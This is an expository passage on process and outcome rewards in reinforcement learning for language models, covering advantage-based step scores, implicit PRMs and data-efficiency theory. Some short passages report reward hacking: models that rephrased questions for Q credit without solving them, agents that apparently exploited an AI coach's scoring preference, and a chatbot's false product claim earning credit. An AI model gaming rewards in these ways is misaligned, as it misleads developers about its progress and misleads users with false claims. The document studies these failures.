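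Using Q as the reward leaves out the subtraction of the model's chance of success before the step. Suppose that chance is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 after the model adds the line "Three fifths of 200 is also 120". The line's advantage is 0, but its Q is 0.5, so a model rewarded with the sum of Q gains 0.5 each time it writes an equally useless line. In training runs by Setlur and colleagues, models rewarded with Q from a strong completer learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

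Jia and colleagues prove that the failure can occur without extra steps, using a counterexample in which every trajectory has exactly two steps. The first action leads to state b or state c and gives no reward. The second action gives the reward and ends the episode. The completing policy μ goes to b and always takes the worse second action.

| Path | True reward | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
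| b, better action | **1** | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = **1** |
| b, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = **7/6** | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises Q goes to c and earns 2/3 instead of 1. Its Q score at the first step already includes the 1/2 that μ would earn at c, and its Q score at the second step includes the actual reward, so part of the same reward is counted twice. The advantages add up to the true reward in every row because V₀ is zero here.

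Using Q is harmless when a learner only compares possible next steps from the same state. Those steps share the same V, so Q and the advantage rank them identically. Adding up Q over a trajectory, as reinforcement learning does with rewards, causes the problem.

In practice, the learner has only an estimate of the advantage. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Let ε_stat be the root-mean-square error of the estimate over the data, and let ε_alg be how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy under the estimated reward. Then the true value of the trained policy is below the best possible by at most

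2H · √C · ε_stat + ε_alg

where C measures state-action coverage: it is the largest factor by which any policy could meet a situation and action more often than the data do. (The paper defines ε_stat by the squared error, but its proof gives the bound in this form.) With ten steps, C = 4 and an error of 0.01, the first term is 0.4, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. The theorem therefore shows that the method is sound in principle, since the loss vanishes as the estimate improves, but it guarantees little when the estimate is rough or the coverage poor.

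### Choosing the completer

The choice of completer affects how fast the model learns, but not which policy is best. Setlur and colleagues call the completing policy the prover, and add its advantage, multiplied by a weight α, to the usual reward for a right answer. Using the model in training as the prover changes only the size of the average update, because a policy-gradient method already weights each step by that model's own advantage, on average.

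A very weak prover fails from almost every step and a very strong one succeeds from almost every step. In both cases the advantages are close to zero and carry little information. Setlur and colleagues vary the strength by giving the model K attempts and counting a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, the best of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose the model has to choose between two steps:

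| Attempts, K | Hard problem: gap between steps with Q of 0.05 and 0.20 | Easier problem: gap between steps with Q of 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | **0.30** |
| 4 | **0.40** | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

With four attempts, the better step stands out on the hard problem, but the difference nearly disappears on the easier one. A theorem in the paper generalises this for an idealised update with exact advantages. The guaranteed improvement grows as the prover's advantages vary more across the actions the model takes, and shrinks if they rank those actions very differently from the model's own advantages. A prover can therefore be weaker than the model it helps to train.

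The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. Beam search extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. When it included scores for progress, it was over 8 per cent more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions. Best-of-4 provers worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than when it was its own prover.

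In reinforcement learning, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models became over 7 per cent more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1 or 2 per cent. The sixfold speed-up is measured in training iterations, so it excludes the completions needed to train the scorer. In later experiments by Singh and colleagues, plain GRPO performed better once the comparison included the compute used for completions.

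### Step scores without completions

The easiest way to label steps is to give every step the same label as the final answer. *FreePRM* (2025) starts from such labels, which would mark the three correct opening lines of a failed notebook solution as incorrect. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, its PRM can assign some probability to a third option, a "buffer", when a label looks unreliable.

Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels by choosing a particular form for the reward model. Their implicit PRM is a language model π_θ, and its score for a whole answer y is

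r(y) = β · log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_ref is a fixed reference model. They train π_θ so that right answers get high scores and wrong answers low ones, using final outcomes only. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token, and each term serves as that token's reward. If π_θ gives the "90" in the false line a tenth of the probability that π_ref gives it, the token's reward is β · ln 0.1, or −0.12 at β = 0.05, the value they used.

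They prove that the running total after t steps equals

q_t = β · log(average of e^(r(y)/β) over the completions π_ref would write)

The quantity being averaged is the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging it over all the continuations π_ref might write leaves only the ratio for the text so far, because π_θ's probabilities for the rest add up to 1. So q_t summarises the scores of all possible completions without sampling any of them. It lies between their average, which corresponds to the soft label, and their maximum, which corresponds to the hard label. If half the completions score 1 and half score 0, q_t is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = 0.05, close to the hard label of 1.

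The equation holds for any π_θ, even one that has learned the wrong thing. It guarantees that the token scores agree with the model's own scores for whole answers, but not that a low score falls on an actual mistake. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that such token rewards fit the training data well but often generalise poorly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also treats them as step supervision whose faithfulness still needs improvement.

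The test results are mixed. Yuan and colleagues found that implicit PRMs chose right answers more often than their own version of Math-Shepherd, and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not help further. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports the opposite ranking on that task, with the implicit PRM averaging 49.6 per cent, the PRM with rollout labels 53.8 and a majority vote 50.2. On *ProcessBench*, with the same 7-billion-parameter base model, the implicit PRM scored higher, with an F1 of 32.5 against 27.8.

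A fixed PRM becomes easier to exploit as the policy learns what the PRM rewards. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduces PRIME, which keeps training the implicit PRM alongside the policy. In each round, the policy writes solutions, a program checks their answers, and the PRM learns from the results and supplies a reward for each token. Human labels would be impractical here because people would have to label new solutions in every round.

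*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) reports that PRIME raised one model's average score on six benchmarks from 23.3 to 36.0, but that its token rewards are only as good as what the PRM has learned during the run. The paper's own method takes token rewards from a PRM already trained to judge whether steps are correct. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says PRIME also requires outcomes that are either right or wrong, and instead fits implicit rewards to comparisons between whole trajectories.

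### Looking for the weakest link

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* starts from the premise that a chain of reasoning, like a proof, is correct only if every step is correct. A failed solution must therefore contain at least one error. Finding the faulty steps resembles multiple-instance learning, where a learner has labels for groups of items and must work out which items are responsible for each label. For example, a pathologist may know that a slide contains a tumour without having marked where.

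Here the items are the prefixes of a solution, and the PRM gives each prefix a probability p_t that it contains an error. The method combines these into one prediction for the whole solution,

p̂ = sum over t of w_t · p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (sum over j of e^(p_j/α))

and trains the PRM to make p̂ match the check of the final answer. Prefixes that look more suspicious get more weight, and the temperature α sets how much more. Suppose the PRM assigns 0.1 to the first three prefixes of the failed notebook solution and 0.9 to the other seven. Their plain average is 0.66 and their maximum 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.77 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 0.2.

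The PRM learns where errors are by comparing solutions. When a solution reaches the right answer, training lowers the error probability of every prefix in it. This includes openings such as "200 × 2 = 400", which occur in both right and wrong solutions. Prefixes with the false line keep a high error probability because they occur mostly in wrong solutions.

Using the maximum would follow the logic more directly, but it failed in the researchers' preliminary tests. The PRM learned to judge only the last prefix, which contains the entire solution, and gave all earlier prefixes a trivial value, so it became an ORM. The weighted sum prevents this by giving every prefix some influence. The paper proves that, for a small enough α, minimising the expected loss recovers the true label of every prefix. The proof assumes that right answers never come from faulty reasoning, and it requires a mild condition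 on how often correct prefixes appear in failed solutions.

The researchers trained their PRM on Math-Shepherd's solutions without the step labels. All the methods here used the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

| Method | *ProcessBench* F1 | Average accuracy, best of N |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout labels (Math-Shepherd) | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| Rollout labels with noise reduction (*SCAN*) | 29.1 | 54.2% |
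| Implicit PRM | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| Ranking steps by Q (PQM) | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| Weakest link | **40.2** | **55.2%** |

The method did best on average without any extra completions. But the researchers chose α by testing values on the MATH part of *ProcessBench*, which has human step labels, so the average is slightly inflated. It is also well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained by training the same base model on human labels. The two models were also trained on different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

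Another of the paper's experiments suggests where the gap comes from. The researchers reduced the human labels in PRM800K to one label per solution, indicating whether it contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on these single labels, with α = 0.2, came close to one trained on all the step labels. So the method could largely recover the position of an error from one label for the whole solution, as long as that label was based on the reasoning. A label based only on the final answer would count the lucky notebook solution as error-free and teach the PRM to accept "200 − 120 = 90".

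### When there is no reliable final check

All these methods need a way to tell whether a completion succeeded. Advice on a career or a difficult conversation has no answer key, so developers would have to use a reward model trained on people's ratings instead. The step scores would then measure progress towards a high rating.

Suppose a shopping chatbot's conversations earn an average final rating of 0.4 when continued from just before it describes a television, and 0.9 when continued from just after it falsely claims that the television has 8K resolution. The claim gets an advantage of +0.5, probably the highest of any step in the conversation. Better sampling would make this estimate more precise, but the claim would still get credit it doesn't deserve. The step scores add up to the final rating minus a constant, so they favour the same policy as the ratings, even where the ratings are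 wrong.

An AI judge can score steps without an outcome, but its preferences then shape what the model learns. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, trained three agents to work together on data analysis. A larger language model, the "coach", scored each action from 0 to 10 using the agent's role, its input and any error messages. The coach received measurements of the final result only when scoring the last action. At the best point in training, the success rate on six held-out tasks was 16.7 percentage points higher than at the start.

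With further training, success at sorting items into categories fell from 56.2 per cent back to its starting level of 43.8 per cent, while success at predicting numbers stayed at 87.5 per cent. The coach had given the number-prediction tasks higher scores throughout, by 0.5 to 1.8 points depending on the agent and the stage of training. The researchers suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. They could detect the problem because the held-out tasks had known answers.

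## When a final rating is statistically enough

Rollouts and implicit reward models turn final outcomes into step scores, so the outcomes must contain some information about the steps. A learner that receives only final ratings generally needs more trajectories than one that receives a reward for every step. Theorists have shown that, under certain conditions, it needs more by only a polynomial factor in the horizon H, such as H or H².

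### Working out step rewards from totals

Suppose an agent sets up a server in two stages, choosing A or B and then C or D. The final score is the sum of a reward for each stage, and the learner sees only the total. B followed by D scores 0.2, B followed by C scores 0.6, and A followed by D scores 0.5. C is therefore worth 0.4 more than D, so A followed by C, which nobody has tried, must score 0.9, the highest of the four combinations.

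The totals are not enough to determine how much of the 0.5 belongs to A and how much to D. This doesn't matter, because adding 0.1 to both options at one stage and subtracting 0.1 from both at the other leaves every total unchanged. With 20 stages of two options each, there are 1,048,576 combinations, but 21 exact totals are enough to predict the rest. These are the total for any starting combination and the totals for the 20 combinations that differ from it at a single stage.

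Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, apply this idea to noisy scores and to actions that affect later states. They treat each final score as an equation in which the score equals the unknown reward for each state-action pair times the number of times that pair occurred, summed over all pairs, plus noise. Least squares gives the step rewards that best fit all the equations. With S states, A actions and K episodes, regret is at most of order S · A · H · √K if the learner already knows how actions change the state. If it must learn this too, the bound for a computationally tractable version is of order S² · A^(3/2) · H^(3/2) · √K. Both bounds are polynomial in H. They study final scores partly because users who have to rate every screen of an app may lose patience and become more negative.

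*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives only a single rating, good or bad, at the end of each episode. The paper assumes that a formula with unknown parameters generates these ratings. Under this assumption, its algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

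### Two kinds of coverage

A bound that grows with the number of states is little use when nearly every state is new. Later work instead measures how well the data represent what a new policy would do. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s at step h and takes action a, and let d^π(τ) be the probability that it produces the whole trajectory τ. If π_data is the policy that collected the data, the two measures are

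C_sa(π) = maximum over h, s and a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^π_data(s, a)

C_traj(π) = maximum over τ of d^π(τ) / d^π_data(τ)

The first is for state-action coverage and the second for trajectory coverage. A higher number means worse coverage.

Suppose the server agent collected its data by choosing at random between two options at each of 20 stages, and the state is only the stage number. A policy that always picks the better option does so with probability 1, compared with 1/2 in the data, so C_sa is 2. But each trajectory in the data matches that policy's sequence of 20 choices with probability only 1/2²⁰, so C_traj is 1,048,576. Each extra stage doubles C_traj and leaves C_sa unchanged.

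C_sa cannot exceed C_traj. The probability of a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through them, and a ratio of two such sums cannot be larger than the largest ratio between their corresponding terms.

A learner that sees step rewards can check its estimate for each state and action separately, so state-action coverage is usually enough. If it sees only final scores, it can check only the total for each trajectory, so the obvious way to bound its error on a new policy uses trajectory coverage. By that bound, final scores would be exponentially worse than step rewards in the server example.

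### From final scores to step rewards

Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough for final scores too. Their theorem has four premises:

- The final score is the exact sum of the step rewards, and lies between 0 and 1.
- Each step's reward depends only on the current state and action.
- The data are n independent trajectories from one policy, which also chooses its actions by the current state alone.
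- The learner has a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, and the true one is among them.

The learner picks the candidate r̂ whose step rewards, added up, come closest to the final scores:

r̂ = the r in 𝓡 that minimises the sum over the data of (r(τ) − final score)²

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy and J_r̂(π) its value under the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a constant, the gap between them is at most

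H^(3/2) · √(C_sa(π) · ln(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

for every policy π. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories, and doubling the horizon takes eight times as many. The number of candidates matters much less, since ln|𝓡| is about 14 for a million candidates and 21 for a billion.

Developers can therefore use final scores with a method designed for step rewards. They split the data in half, fit r̂ on the first half, and use it to fill in the missing rewards in the second. Then they run any algorithm that learns from a fixed set of trajectories with step rewards. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the algorithm's error plus a term like the one above.

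In that term, C_sa has to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, not just the best one, because an algorithm searching for high reward may choose a policy whose reward r̂ overestimates, and r̂ is already fixed by then. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic method avoids this problem. It evaluates each policy with an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data. This prevents a policy from being chosen because its reward was overestimated, so only coverage of the best policy matters.

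The amount of data needed to learn from step rewards also grows with C_sa in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than a lack of information in final scores. However, the theorem allows a gap that is polynomial in H, which can be large. For an agent that takes 64 turns, a factor of H means 64 times as many rated trajectories.

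### Why errors cannot keep cancelling

The fit guarantees only that the errors in the step rewards add up to nearly zero on the trajectories in the data. A reward that is much too high at one step could cancel out one that is much too low at another. If a new policy kept the first step and changed the second, the errors would no longer cancel out.

The states that trajectories share prevent this. Suppose that an agent can reach a state by A or B and leave it by C or D, and that the data contain all four combinations equally often. Here are two possible patterns of error in the fitted rewards:

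| Error at A | Error at B | Error at C | Error at D | A–C total | A–D total | B–C total | B–D total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | **+0.6** | **−0.6** | 0 |

The errors in the first row cancel on every path, including any that a new policy might prefer, so they are harmless. The errors in the second row cancel on two paths but produce large errors on the other two. The data contain the two paths with large errors, so least squares would reject this pattern.

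The general proof extends this reasoning to H steps. If a state appears often in the data, the total error before it must be nearly the same for every way of reaching it, and the total error after it must be nearly the same for every way of continuing. Otherwise, some combinations of the two in the data would have large total errors. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and a new policy can visit them at most C_sa times as often as the data does. Most of the new policy's trajectories therefore pass only through states where the errors are nearly constant in this way.

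This result is the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma. It implies that the mean squared error of the totals under a new policy is at most about H³ · C_sa times the error in the data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and reduced the dependence on H. One consequence of their version is

(average error under π)² ≤ H · C_sa(π) · (mean squared error in the data)

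For the server agent, H · C_sa is 40, so its average error under the new policy is at most √40 (about 6.3) times the root-mean-square error in the data. Trajectory coverage would give a bound of √1,048,576 (1,024) times that error.

The argument requires a data-collecting policy whose choice of action depends only on the current state, not on how it got there. If the policy always followed A with C and B with D, each of the four actions would appear in half the trajectories, and C_sa would be at most 2 for any new policy. But the errors in the second row would cancel on every recorded trajectory, and a new policy that followed A with D would have an error of 0.6.

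### Comparisons instead of scores

Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to comparisons between whole answers by replacing least squares with the Bradley–Terry fit. The bound still depends on C_sa rather than C_traj, and it includes the usual factor that is exponential in the range of total rewards.

They prove a bound of the same form for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Most earlier guarantees for DPO relied on trajectory coverage. The new one assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the best policy is among the candidates. It also limits how far any candidate policy can move a trajectory's probability from its original value.

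### When the learner collects its own data

A learner that explores does not depend on a fixed dataset, but it has to find the useful states itself. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) measure this difficulty by coverability, C_cov, a property of the environment. It is the lowest state-action coefficient that any single data distribution could achieve for all the policies under consideration. In the 20-stage example, C_cov is 2 because random choices cover every policy to within a factor of 2.

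With total reward again between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about C_cov · H³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the candidate functions. In each round, the algorithm searches for a reward function and a value function together. It favours pairs that give the starting state a high value, and penalises pairs that fit the observed totals poorly or whose two functions are inconsistent with each other. It then runs the policy implied by the chosen value function for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, once for each h from 1 to H. The differences between these runs help isolate what each step contributes.

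It might seem simpler to fit the rewards first and then explore with a standard method for step rewards. Chen and colleagues give a two-step example in which this fails. The first action makes no difference, and two reward functions are possible:

| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | **0.40** | 0.39 |
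| Rival rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | **0.39** |

As long as the learner has tried only action 2, both functions fit its data perfectly. If the fit returns the rival, action 2 looks best, so the learner tries it again and gets another total of 0.39. It never tries action 1 and loses 0.01 in every episode. Exploration does not help, because the standard method treats the fitted rewards as if it had observed them. A joint search still considers the true rewards, under which action 1 would earn 0.40. Trying action 1 once then rules out the rival.

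When actions have predictable effects, Chen and colleagues need only a value function, because the change in value from one state to the next implies the reward. Yuan and colleagues use a similar idea to train language models, using the model's own token scores as values. Their method scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks. Since their method and GRPO both learn only from final answers, the result suggests that better algorithms can get more out of the same feedback, but it does not compare final answers with step labels.

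### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a sharper estimate of how much data is needed when learning from a fixed dataset. They allow noisy final scores, provided that the average score for each trajectory equals its true total reward. Their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between finding rewards and values that fit the data but are unfavourable to the current policy, and shifting the policy towards actions that still have a high value. It needs about H⁴ · C_sa/ε² trajectories, where C_sa depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

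They also prove that some problems require at least order H⁴/ε² trajectories, whatever the algorithm. For comparison, they cite an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² for learning from step rewards.

These bounds use a different scale from the earlier ones. Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so the total can reach H, and an error of ε is only ε/H of the maximum. The last column below puts all the results on one scale, where η is the error as a share of the highest possible total:

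| Result | Highest total | Trajectories, as stated | Trajectories for error η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores, fitting rewards first | 1 | H³ · C_sa/ε² | H³ · C_sa/η² |
| Final scores, exploring | 1 | H³ · C_cov/ε² | H³ · C_cov/η² |
| Final scores, OPAC | H | H⁴ · C_sa/ε² | **H² · C_sa/η²** |
| Step rewards, lower bound | H | H³/ε² | **H/η²** |

On the common scale, OPAC's guarantee is better than the first result's by a factor of H, although its stated exponent is higher. The conversion is inexact because in the first two results a single step can carry the whole reward, while Ren and Xie limit each step to a 1/H share.

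Ren and Xie's hard problem is a chain like the server example, with one state per step and two actions, and the data come from random choices. At each step, one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, so a wrong choice lowers the average reward by Δ. The final label is H with probability (total reward)/H and 0 otherwise, so it equals the total reward on average but is very noisy.

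The number of labelled trajectories a learner needs depends largely on the noise in the labels. With H = 20 and Δ = 0.1, the two actions have average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. To find the better action at a step, a learner can compare the average label of trajectories with each action. If the labels have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between these averages has a standard error of about 2σ/√n over n trajectories. When the standard error is 0.05, half the true gap, the learner picks the better action at about 98 per cent of steps.

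| What the learner sees | σ | Trajectories needed | Order for a total error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate pass or fail for each step | 0.5 | 400 | H²/ε² |
| The number of passes | 2.2 | 8,000 | H³/ε² |
| 20 or 0, with the right average | 10 | 160,000 | H⁴/ε² |

The last column follows because a total error of ε corresponds to a gap of about ε/H per step, so n grows as σ²H²/ε². Replacing separate step results with their sum multiplies n by H, since the noise from the other 19 steps obscures each step's effect. The all-or-nothing label multiplies n by H again. If the total were exact, 21 well-chosen trajectories would be enough for any ε, and with exact step rewards, two would be enough.

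Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H in their comparison to compressing H rewards into one label. In this chain, how the label compresses them matters just as much. A thumbs up or down resembles the label in the last row, while a careful score out of 20 may be closer to the one in the second row. Developers could also ask 20 people for independent verdicts on each trajectory, which would reduce σ to 2.2, but 8,000 trajectories would then need 160,000 ratings.

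The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than their exponents suggest, because OPAC's bound omits logarithms of the number of candidate functions. The chain has 2^H possible reward functions, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to H. OPAC's guarantee for this problem may therefore be weaker than H⁴/ε² by about another factor of H.

For comparisons, Ren and Xie obtain the same leading dependence on H and C_sa, multiplied by constants from the Bradley–Terry model. These constants depend on the range of total rewards, which is H on their scale. They can therefore grow exponentially with H unless raters become less sensitive to each point of reward as trajectories get longer.

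### What the guarantees require

The final ratings must be right on average. The theorems show how much harder it is to learn without step rewards, but they don't cover misleading ratings, such as those from customers who believe a shopping chatbot's false claim.

The total must also be a sum over the steps, and many judgements are not. The notebook solution is sound only if all ten steps are correct, so its value is closer to a product, which is zero if any step scores zero. For such an objective, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with H even when state-action coverage is good.

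Each reward must depend only on the current state and action. This condition fails if an early mistake makes a rater score later steps lower. For example, skipping a backup at step three may lower an agent's rating only if the agent deletes the wrong file at step nine.

Developers can formally repair both problems by including the whole history in the state. Any final score is then a sum of step rewards in which every reward except the last is zero, and the last can depend on everything before it. But this makes coverage worse, because states that include their whole history are much rarer in the data.

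The guarantees are useless without adequate coverage. If no recorded fix for the shop's slow sales page ever deletes the page's stored results, C_sa is infinite for a policy that does, and the ratings can't be used to judge how good that policy is. Rating each step of the same fixes would leave the same gap in coverage.

Finally, an algorithm that is guaranteed to need little data is not necessarily practical to run. The better of Efroni and colleagues' two bounds for known environments comes from an algorithm that is too hard to compute in general, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their main method. Efroni and colleagues also point out that a plain policy-gradient method can need exponentially many episodes when good behaviour is hard to find. These guarantees therefore do not apply to GRPO training just because it uses final scores.

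### When the state is the whole text

In the usual description of a language model, the state is the prompt plus every token so far. Two solutions to the notebook problem that begin with different words never share a state again, even if both correctly conclude that 80 notebooks are left. The argument against cancelling errors relies on trajectories that meet and then separate, but these trajectories can't meet again once they have separated.

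The last state and action contain the whole trajectory, so the probability of reaching them equals the probability of producing that trajectory. C_sa is therefore at least C_traj, and since it can never be larger, the two are equal. If the server agent's state included a record of its earlier choices, C_sa would rise from 2 to 1,048,576.

When discussing DPO, Jia and colleagues themselves note that state-action coverage essentially becomes trajectory coverage at the level of tokens, so the exponential saving disappears. They expect their bounds to be more useful in areas such as robotics, where a machine can reach the same position by many routes.

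Under the theorem's premises, final scores for language models still need at most polynomially more data than step rewards. But the guarantees for both depend on C_sa, so both can become too weak to be useful. A small change to the model is enough to cause this. If a new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1 per cent more probable than the old one did, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times more probable.

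The penalty for drifting from the original model limits the damage. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, where β is the strength of the penalty, no answer's probability rises by more than a factor of e^(range of rewards/β), however long the answer is. Data from the original model therefore cover that solution to within that factor, which is large when the penalty is weak.

Coverage ratios may also be too strict a test. Under these ratios, the line "200 − 120 = 90" counts as a new case whenever the words before it change, while a reward model may recognise the same mistake in thousands of differently worded solutions. Ren and Xie note that theorists could relax the ratio by counting only differences that the candidate functions can detect. Evidence from one solution could then apply to others with different wording, and the saving might return. Whether it does depends on how well real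 reward models generalise from one wording to another, which these theorems do not address.

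## When a final rating needs exponentially more data

The polynomial bounds require that the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, that the data cover what a good policy would do, and that ratings still change when the reward changes. For each condition, theorists have constructed problems that violate it. In all of these problems, a learner with only final ratings can need exponentially more data than one with more frequent feedback.

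### A lock that clicks

Kausik and colleagues describe a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. The agent sets one digit at a time and hears a click only if that digit and all earlier ones are right.

Suppose the lock has four digits with ten options each, and every click is clear. The agent can try options for the first digit until it hears a click, keep that digit and move on to the second. This takes at most ten tries per digit, or 40 in all. If the agent learns only whether the lock opens, each failure rules out only one combination, and it may need all 10,000 tries. A fifth digit would raise the maximum by ten tries with clicks and by 90,000 without them.

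The model also allows for unreliable clicks, where a right digit clicks with probability q on each try. If q is 0.5, a right digit has a 1 in 128 chance of giving no click in seven tries. An agent that tries each option up to seven times therefore opens the lock within 280 tries with a probability of about 97 per cent.

With feedback only at the end, the A^H combinations are like separate slot machines, because the agent learns almost nothing about the others from trying one. Kausik and colleagues give a lower bound on regret of order √(A^H · K) over K episodes for any algorithm. Growth with √K is typical of noisy feedback. If the agent can clearly see whether the lock opens, regret stops growing once it finds the combination.

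Clicks help only an algorithm that uses the link between one digit and the next. The two main algorithms in the paper learn the reward at each step separately, and the complexity of the reward functions they have to learn is at least A^h at digit h. So their guarantees remain exponential even with a click at every digit. The researchers therefore turn to GOLF, an existing algorithm that treats the history as the state and makes its value estimates at consecutive steps consistent with each other. Its regret is at most of order

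p · H · √(d · d_C · K)

where p is the number of feedback times and d_C measures the size of the class of value functions. The remaining quantity, d, measures how hard it is to correct the predictions at one step once those at all earlier steps are nearly right. For the lock, d is A with feedback at every digit and at least A^H − 2 with feedback only at the end.

In this model, the feedback times also determine when the agent earns reward, so these regret bounds don't compare two kinds of feedback on the same task. An agent that gets three digits right and the fourth wrong earns some reward for each click in one version and none in the other. The figures of 40 and 10,000 avoid this problem because both are numbers of tries until the lock opens.

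### When every step must succeed

With feedback only at the end, the lock follows an all-success rule: a trajectory scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie study this rule for a learner with a fixed dataset. Each step has a reward of 0 or 1, and the value of a trajectory is their product,

R(τ) = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_H

Suppose the agent that sets up a server in 20 stages has one right option and one wrong one at each stage, the server works only if all 20 choices are right, and the data come from random choices. State-action coverage is good, with C_sa equal to 2, but only one random trajectory in 1,048,576 succeeds. A dataset of 10,000 trajectories therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing a success. Without a success, the learner can rule out at most 10,000 combinations and has no reason to prefer any of the remaining million. If raters judged every choice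 separately, one trajectory would be enough, because the agent could keep the right choices and switch the wrong ones.

Ren and Xie prove that for some problems of this kind, with C_sa at most 2 and fully predictable actions, the expected loss is at least

¼ · (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

after n trajectories, for any learner. Getting the loss below 1/8 therefore takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps.

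Good state-action coverage helps with sums because a change at one stage has the same effect on the total whatever happens at the other stages, so the learner can estimate that effect from all its trajectories. With a product, the change affects the result only if the other 19 choices are right, which almost never happens in random data.

Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient, κ. It compares how much two candidate reward functions, r and r′, differ at individual steps with how much they differ in the final result:

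κ = maximum over r and r′ of [sum over h of average (r_h − r′_h)²] / [average (R(τ; r) − R(τ; r′))²]

The averages are over the trajectories in the data. If two candidates for the server disagree about the right option at only one stage, their rewards at that stage differ by 1 whichever option the agent chooses, so the numerator is 1. Their final results differ on two of the 1,048,576 possible trajectories, so the ratio is 524,288. If they disagree at all 20 stages, the ratio is about 10.5 million. If the final score were the number of right choices, the ratio would be 1 in both cases.

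A second coefficient, χ, measures how much information is lost in planning. Under the all-success rule, the value of getting a step right is multiplied by the chance that the remaining steps succeed. If that chance is close to zero, right and wrong choices look almost equally bad. For ordinary sums, χ is 1.

For objectives that a learner can evaluate one step at a time, and with the range and smoothness of the objective fixed, a generalised version of Ren and Xie's algorithm needs at most about

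(κ · H² · C_sa + χ · H⁴) / ε²

trajectories. This is polynomial in H if both coefficients are. Step labels make κ unnecessary, because the learner no longer has to infer the step rewards from the result.

A problem with a large κ is not necessarily hard. Even when step rewards are simply added up, κ can be infinite because different step rewards can give the same totals, yet Ren and Xie's guarantee for sums does not use κ.

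The amount of data needed also depends on where raters stop labelling. If the server's raters stop at the first wrong choice, as OpenAI's labellers did with mathematics, they label stage 20 only when the first 19 choices are right, which happens in one random trajectory in 524,288. Learning the last stage from random data would still take exponentially many trajectories. The agent with the lock gets the same kind of feedback but avoids this problem because it can choose its own attempts and start each one with the digits it has already found. A fixed dataset from a competent model would also avoid it, because many of its trajectories would have the first 19 choices right.

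### Two steps that hide each other

Learning from only the total reward can require exponentially more data than learning from step rewards, even when a trajectory has just two steps and its value is an ordinary sum. Chen and colleagues construct a class of two-step problems in which the learner already knows how actions change the state. Each reward depends on a weighted sum of d features passed through a fixed function, and the learner has to find the weights. With step rewards, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best policy. With only the total, getting within 0.1 of the best policy with probability 3/4 takes at least order e^(c·d) episodes, for some positive constant c.

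The proof shows that learning from the total is as hard as a known problem, the ReLU linear bandit. In that problem, every action earns the same amount unless it points close enough to a hidden direction. A space with many dimensions contains exponentially many directions that are far apart, and trying one without success gives almost no information about the others.

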